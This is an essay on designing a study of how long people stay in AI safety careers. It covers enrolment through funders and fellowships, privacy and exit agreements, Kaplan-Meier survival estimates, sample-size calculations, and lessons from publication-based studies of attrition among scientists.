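Payroll data would miss much of the early part of an AI safety career, when people often live on stipends and grants. Only the individual can reliably report whether they are in a stable job, on a fixed-term contract, fellowship or grant, doing a PhD, or looking for work. Funders and fellowships know who receives their money, so they could invite each recipient to join a study when the funding starts. People could also join through an employer, among other routes, and would stay in the study after leaving that employer.

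### Privacy and exit agreements

Keeping a list of named people who work on AI safety, with their job histories, is risky. A data breach could reveal who is quietly looking for a new job or who told an interviewer that they left because of their manager. Some people also work for governments or don't want future employers to know their views on AI.

AI Watch has a loose policy of honouring a removal request if the person has a good reason and the information isn't easy to find elsewhere. Its example of a good reason is someone moving into a mental health career, whose clients should not be able to look up their personal details. Such a person has left AI safety. If leavers are more likely than others to ask for removal, a register that deletes their entries will increasingly overstate retention. It could instead delete the name and contact details but keep an anonymous record of the start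 and leaving dates, provided the person agrees and nobody could identify them from the dates.

Some counting doesn't require names. When Ben West checked who had stayed in touch with CEA, he compared encrypted email addresses. This let CEA calculate what share of its forum's readers had also donated through its platform without learning who they were. Fellowships could compare their alumni lists in the same way to count people who had attended two programmes, although the method fails when people change their email address.

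Exit agreements are a narrower obstacle. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. A commentator complained that the company's later reply to US senators left unclear whether OpenAI could exclude former staff from tender offers, in which they can sell shares.

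An agreement like this mostly affects what people say about why they left. A promise not to criticize OpenAI would probably not stop anyone from saying they now work at a bank. A study can therefore ask about current employment and reasons for leaving separately, so that people who are nervous about giving reasons can skip that part and still be counted. Former staff may not be sure what their agreements allow, so the researchers should also pay for legal advice and share it with participants.

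### A field too young for long follow-up

Few people could have worked on AI safety for ten years, because few were working on it ten years ago. Suppose 40 people worked in the field in 2016 and 24 of them still do. Ten-year retention would be 60 percent, but with so few people the underlying rate could be from about 45 to 75 percent.

Researchers could get retention figures before 2036 by finding lists of people made years ago, such as workshop attendance sheets or author lists from early papers, and checking what became of everyone on them. Benjamin Todd did this with the attendance list of a 2014 effective altruism retreat. Old lists tend to name people who were already prominent, and they probably stayed at higher rates than lesser-known newcomers from the same year.

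A new study can also enroll veterans. A researcher who started in January 2018 and enrolled in January 2027 would already have worked in the field for nine years. She would count toward the exit rate for the tenth year and every later year, but not for the first nine, because anyone who left during those years could not have enrolled. Statisticians call this delayed entry. Including veterans this way would give an early estimate of how fast experienced people leave, assuming today's newcomers will later behave like them.

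### A workable design

The study should fix its list of people when they enter the field, before anyone knows how their careers turn out. A fellowship would invite everyone it accepts, a funder would invite everyone it gives a first grant, and an employer would invite everyone it hires for safety work. Each person would give consent, a start date, a personal email address they will keep after leaving their job, and a link to a public profile if they have one. Start dates matter because fellows and new employees enter at different stages, and analysts may want to measure retention from the first fellowship or from the first job.

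Programmes should add participants to a shared list while they are still taking part, since reply rates in the fifth MATS cohort halved between the end of the main programme and the end of the extension. People who changed jobs would stay on the list. Duplicates would have to be merged, since many people would join through two programmes.

Each October, everyone would answer the same question: what did you mostly do in the first week of this month? Asking about a specific week makes it harder for people to answer with what they plan to do or how they loosely identify. The question should take less time to answer than 80,000 Hours' two-minute census.

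| Main activity that week | How to count it |
| --- | --- |
| Open-ended job in AI safety | In the field, stable |
| Fixed-term job, fellowship or grant in AI safety | In the field, temporary |
| PhD or other degree focused on AI safety | In the field, studying |
| AI safety for less than half of working time | Report separately |
| Looking for AI safety work, on leave, or between grants | On a break |
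| AI work unrelated to safety | Left |
| Anything else | Left |

A person on a break in one October would stay in the count. If she had not returned by the next October, the analysts would record her as having left when the break began, so the most recent year's rate would always be provisional. The table also separates stable from temporary work, which would distinguish a programme whose alumni hold a series of six-month posts from one whose alumni have settled jobs.

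The researchers would look up the public profiles of people who don't answer. Profile tracing introduces errors, so the researchers should also trace a random sample of people who did answer, to estimate and correct for those errors. They should publish how many people they couldn't find and what the retention rate would be if all of them had left.

Anyone who reports leaving would be offered an interview with a neutral body, such as a university research group that has no grants to give and no jobs to fill. The interviewer's independence matters because leavers may want a reference from a former manager or a grant from the funder that paid for their fellowship, and so may not speak freely to either. Interviewees could also say whether they expect to come back.

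The body would then publish pooled rates each year, by type of work and by route into the field. It would need a minimum group size, perhaps 30 people, and it would have to check that nobody could work out a smaller group's figures by subtraction. If it published exits for all 40 people at European nonprofits and again for the 36 outside Norway, readers could calculate how many of the 4 in Norway had left.

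### Survival curves

A study like this would always include people who had not left yet, whose careers are called "censored." Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain that cancer researchers need special methods because their data are also censored and typically contain many early events and few late ones. Survival analysis works for any event with a date, not only death. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, a tutorial for medical researchers, gives hospitalization and the recurrence of cancer as examples.

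The standard method is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It needs two facts about each person, how long the researchers observed them and whether they had left by the end of that time. Each time someone leaves, the method divides the number of leavers *d* by the number *n* who had been in the field at least that long and whom the researchers were still following. Estimated retention at time *t* is the product of these steps up to *t*:

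*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

In an invented group of ten people, four left the field after 5, 12, 26 and 33 months. The other six are still in it after 9, 16, 20, 30, 40 and 48 months.

| Month | People still followed | Left | Share who stayed | Estimated retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 12 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 79% |
| 26 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 63% |
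| 33 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 42% |

At month 12 only eight people count, because one has left and another has been in the field for only nine months. The second person still counted in the first row. People who haven't left therefore count towards the estimate for as long as they have been observed, then stop counting without being treated as leavers.

Six of the ten are still there, so a simple count gives 60 percent retention. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of retention at 33 months is 42 percent, which is lower because four of those six have been there for less than 33 months. On a graph, the estimate drops at each exit and stays flat in between.

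The retention curve is least reliable at its right-hand end. At month 33 only three people were still being followed, so one departure lowered the estimate by 21 percentage points. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate the uncertainty, gives a range of roughly 1 to 83 percent for the new estimate. Published curves should show the number of people still followed beneath each year, and readers should ignore the curve where that number is small.

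The method also assumes that people the researchers no longer follow are as likely to leave as those they still follow. This is reasonable for someone missing from later rows because she started recently, but less so for someone who stopped answering emails. If the nine-month person in the example had quit at that point and ignored the questionnaire, the last estimate would fall from 42 to 37 percent.

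Losing touch with participants early in a study distorts its estimates most. *Using a Counting Process Method to Impute Censored Follow-Up Time Data* works through an example of 250 cancer patients, about 10 percent of whom had incomplete follow-up, mostly from early in the study. Estimated five-year survival was about 26 percent before the missing times were filled in with simulated values and about 18 percent afterward. The simulated values were only for illustration, but they show how much incomplete follow-up for a tenth of the sample can change an estimate. An AI safety study would almost certainly lose touch with more than a tenth of its participants.

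### How many people a study needs

Suppose the people running the study want to know whether one group leaves faster than another, for instance whether fellows on short grants leave at 10 percent a year when salaried staff leave at 5. They accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. If the two yearly exit rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

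*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.10, the squared term is 7.84, the bracket is 0.1375 and the denominator is 0.0025, so *n* is about 430 people in each group. One group would have around 22 leavers and the other 43. Together the groups would have 860 people, over three-quarters of the 1,100 full-time equivalents in the 2025 headcount.

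A one-year study of two fellowship cohorts of 120 people each, about the size of a recent MATS intake, would be too small to settle whether their exit rates differ modestly. If one cohort's exit rate were 5 percent, the study could reliably detect a difference only if the other's were about 16 percent or more.

CEA's 2021 power analysis arrived at a much smaller number. West calculated that detecting a fall in annual retention from 95 to 90 percent would take 185 people, with the same 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. The numbers differ because the two calculations compare different things. West seems to have used the formula for testing one group against a rate that is known exactly, which gives 185. But his 95 percent was itself an estimate, based on six leavers among 129 people. To compare samples from two years, when both rates are uncertain, CEA would need about 430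 people in each.

Even 185 was more than the 129 West had. He concluded that regular tracking would need a fairly large dataset and a lot of manual work, and wrote that CEA was leaning towards measuring users of its products instead, because there are more of them. That would be a poor substitute for AI safety, since people can read a forum for years after changing careers.

Following people for longer also reduces the number needed, because the gap between the groups widens. The table assumes that exit rates are constant and that the researchers find everyone.

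| Years of follow-up | People per group to tell 5% from 10% a year | People per group to tell 5% from 7% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 430 | 2,200 |
| 2 | 220 | 1,140 |
| 3 | 150 | 780 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 |

After five years, a group with a 5 percent annual exit rate would have lost 23 percent of its members, and a group with a 10 percent rate would have lost 41 percent. About 100 people in each group would be enough to detect that difference, so the study could start small if its funders were willing to wait for the results. A one-year comparison would need 430 people in each group, or 540 if the researchers expected to lose track of a fifth of them. Enrolling more people would not remove any bias caused by those losses.

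A study that enrolled the whole field would have no sampling error in its exit rate for a single year. If 55 of 1,100 people left, the rate was 5 percent. Chance would still affect comparisons between years, because some people leave in one year rather than the next for reasons like a partner's new job. With 1,100 people and rates near 5 percent, I would draw no conclusion from a change of less than about 2 percentage points between years.

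### What studies of scientists have measured

The largest studies of people leaving research use publication records. Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying attrition in science*, followed 142,776 scientists in 38 mostly wealthy countries who first published in 2000, and 232,843 who first published in 2010. They used data to 2022 from Scopus, a database of academic publications, and treated the year after someone's last publication as the year that person left science. Kwiek and Szymula counted scientists as having left only if their last publication was from 2018 or earlier, because some pause and then publish again. They treated anyone who had published after 2018 as not having left yet, and estimated retention by the Kaplan-Meier method.

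They report men and women separately. Adding their counts together gives the following shares still publishing.

| Years since first publication | First published in 2000 | First published in 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 70% | 64% |
| 9 | 55% | 42% |
| 10 | 52% | not available |
| 19 | 32% | not available |

The older cohort lost an average of about 7 percent a year over the first five years. The newer cohort lost more people, so a retention forecast for the scientists of 2010 based on those of 2000 would have been 13 percentage points too high after nine years. An AI safety study that relied on veterans who enrolled late would risk the same error.

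In many occupations the exit rate is highest at the start, but in the 2000 cohort it rose from 4.7 percent in the first year to 8 percent in the third, then fell to 4.5 percent by the twelfth. The first-year rate may be low partly because Kwiek and Szymula included only people with at least two papers, which leaves out everyone who published once and then stopped. A study of AI safety workers that included people only after their second fellowship or first permanent job would also miss those who left before then.

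The rate then rises again, from 4.5 percent in the twelfth year to 7.2 percent in the nineteenth. Few people who started publishing in 2000 would have retired by 2019, and the 2010 cohort's rate also rises in the last years before 2019. I suspect some of these scientists had only paused and will publish again. The authors checked for this and found that no more than about 3 percent of either cohort typically publish only every fourth year, which suggests the error is small. But their check was based on each person's usual frequency, so it would not detect a single long break.

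The averages also hide large differences. In the group of disciplines that includes biochemistry and genetics, 37 percent of women and 31 percent of men in the 2000 cohort had stopped publishing after five years. In physics and astronomy, it was 28 percent of women and 29 percent of men. Differences between countries were even larger. Among women in medicine, 42 percent in Germany were still publishing after ten years, compared with 72 percent in Portugal. *Leaving Science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) used the same kind of data for biologists alone. A later study from the same line of research, *Survivors in science* (2025), covers only people who started in 2000 and were still publishing in 2020 to 2023. Because it deliberately excludes people who stopped publishing, it can describe careers that lasted but can't show how unusual they are.

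Other researchers have used employment records. Kwiek and Szymula describe a study by Katie Spoon and colleagues that combined a ten-year employment census of US professors in 111 fields with a survey about leaving. The census showed that women left academia at higher rates than men at every career stage. Only the survey could show that women were more likely to feel pushed out and men more likely to feel drawn by an attractive opportunity. Damani White-Lewis and colleagues examined the decisions of 2,289 US professors who left their institutions between 2015 and 2019. Older studies examined whether professors intended to leave. This one covered people who had left, though leaving an institution does not always mean leaving academia.

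The NCES teacher study is the closest model for the October question because it interviewed the same people over several years, and a panel of this kind shows status most clearly.

### What publication records would miss in AI safety

Publication data are cheap, cover past years and don't depend on anyone's cooperation, but applying the same method to AI safety would give badly wrong results for much of the workforce. Operations staff, grantmakers and many policy advisers never publish academic papers. Technical researchers often post their results on the Alignment Forum or a company blog, which Scopus doesn't index. A fellow who writes two papers and then joins a company or government team that keeps its work private would appear to have quit. Kwiek and Szymula acknowledge that their definition ignores work in firms and governments, even when that work depends on research experience.

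Publication records can also make people who have left the field look as if they stayed. A safety researcher who moves to a team that makes models more powerful may publish more than before, so analysts would have to classify papers by subject as well as count them. Papers also appear late, so someone who leaves in June might have a conference paper published in December and another the following summer, and would seem to have left a year later than they did.

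Waiting to see whether people return from breaks would delay the results. Kwiek and Szymula counted a person as having left only after four calendar years without a publication. Under this rule, someone whose first and last safety papers came out in 2023 could not be classified until the end of 2027. The number of people in AI safety more than doubled between the 2022 and 2025 headcounts, so a similar rule would leave most of the workforce unclassified. A shorter wait would give faster results but would count more breaks as exits.

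Publication records might still help check the questionnaire for the small group of researchers who publish regularly. If the study found that 20 of them had left the field in a year, and 15 of those had stopped publishing on safety two years later, the records would support the questionnaire's results.

### The case for paying for it, and against

The 2026 forum post argued that the field spends heavily on recruitment and much less on finding out what happens to people afterwards. If someone enters AI safety with a great deal of help and leaves six months later, the placement figure omits most of what happened. The post also argued that it is easier to point to another cohort of thirty people than to one person who stayed effective for five years because of a decent manager and a suitable role. It described this as an ethical problem as well as a practical one, since the field encourages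 people to leave careers and move cities and so has some responsibility for what happens to them next.

The post's author planned a small study and did not ask for large sums. Volunteers would interview people in AI safety, and where possible their families and friends, about how the work had affected those relationships. The author admitted that the programme they had seen was unusually intense and that other high-pressure fields might show the same patterns. Around twenty such interviews could suggest why people leave, but they could not show how many do.

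A commenter on the post thought that surveys of what happens to people entering the field would be cheap and valuable. If unstable contracts turn out to drive people away, the commenter reasoned, funders could lengthen contracts once for everyone, whereas individual support costs more with every additional worker. Part of the argument was also that good practices are easier to adopt while a field is young.

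By a rough estimate, the larger study would also be affordable. If 1,000 people are on the list and 60 percent answer the yearly question, tracing the other 400 at 20 minutes each would take about 130 hours. If 80 people leave and half of them agree to an interview, the interviews and notes would take another 120 hours, at three hours per person. Allowing 500 hours to maintain the list, send reminders and analyse the results brings the total to 750 hours, or a little over two-fifths of a full-time job. Legal advice and secure storage would cost extra, and the first year would take longer. These numbers are all guesses, but the study would cost as much as a small fellowship programme only if they were several times too low.

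The strongest objection may be that nobody would act on the results. If funders would support the same programmes whether their alumni left at 5 percent a year or 15, the money for the study would be better spent on another researcher. The study also needs so many people that it might take years to find a difference large enough to change a decision. But cutting the exit rate by one percentage point in a field of 1,100 would keep 11 more people each year, and it is hard to know whether such a change is possible, or has already happened, without measuring exits.

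Measuring retention could also have bad side effects. Someone who discovers that AI safety research doesn't suit them is right to leave, and a yearly form that classifies them as "left" could feel like a reproach. Funders might treat high retention as a goal and reward programmes for keeping people in jobs they dislike. Fellows already fill in surveys for their programme and their funder, so another one might lower the response rate of all of them. Replacing the existing alumni surveys with the shared question would avoid some of these problems and leave participants with fewer forms than they have now.

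It is harder to justify giving up privacy for convenience, because the people who bear the risk are not the ones who would use the results. A study could sensibly collect no opinions, store interview notes separately from names, and delete contact details on request or after a fixed number of years. Some people would still refuse to take part, perhaps including many who work in government or on sensitive security problems, so the results would describe only those willing to join.

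A pilot would show how serious these objections are before anyone built a register of the whole field. Three or four fellowships could invite everyone they accept in 2027 to take part, ask the October question twice, and publish the share who joined, the share who answered and the share the researchers could trace. If fewer than half agreed to take part, a full study would have most of the weaknesses of the alumni surveys it was meant to replace.
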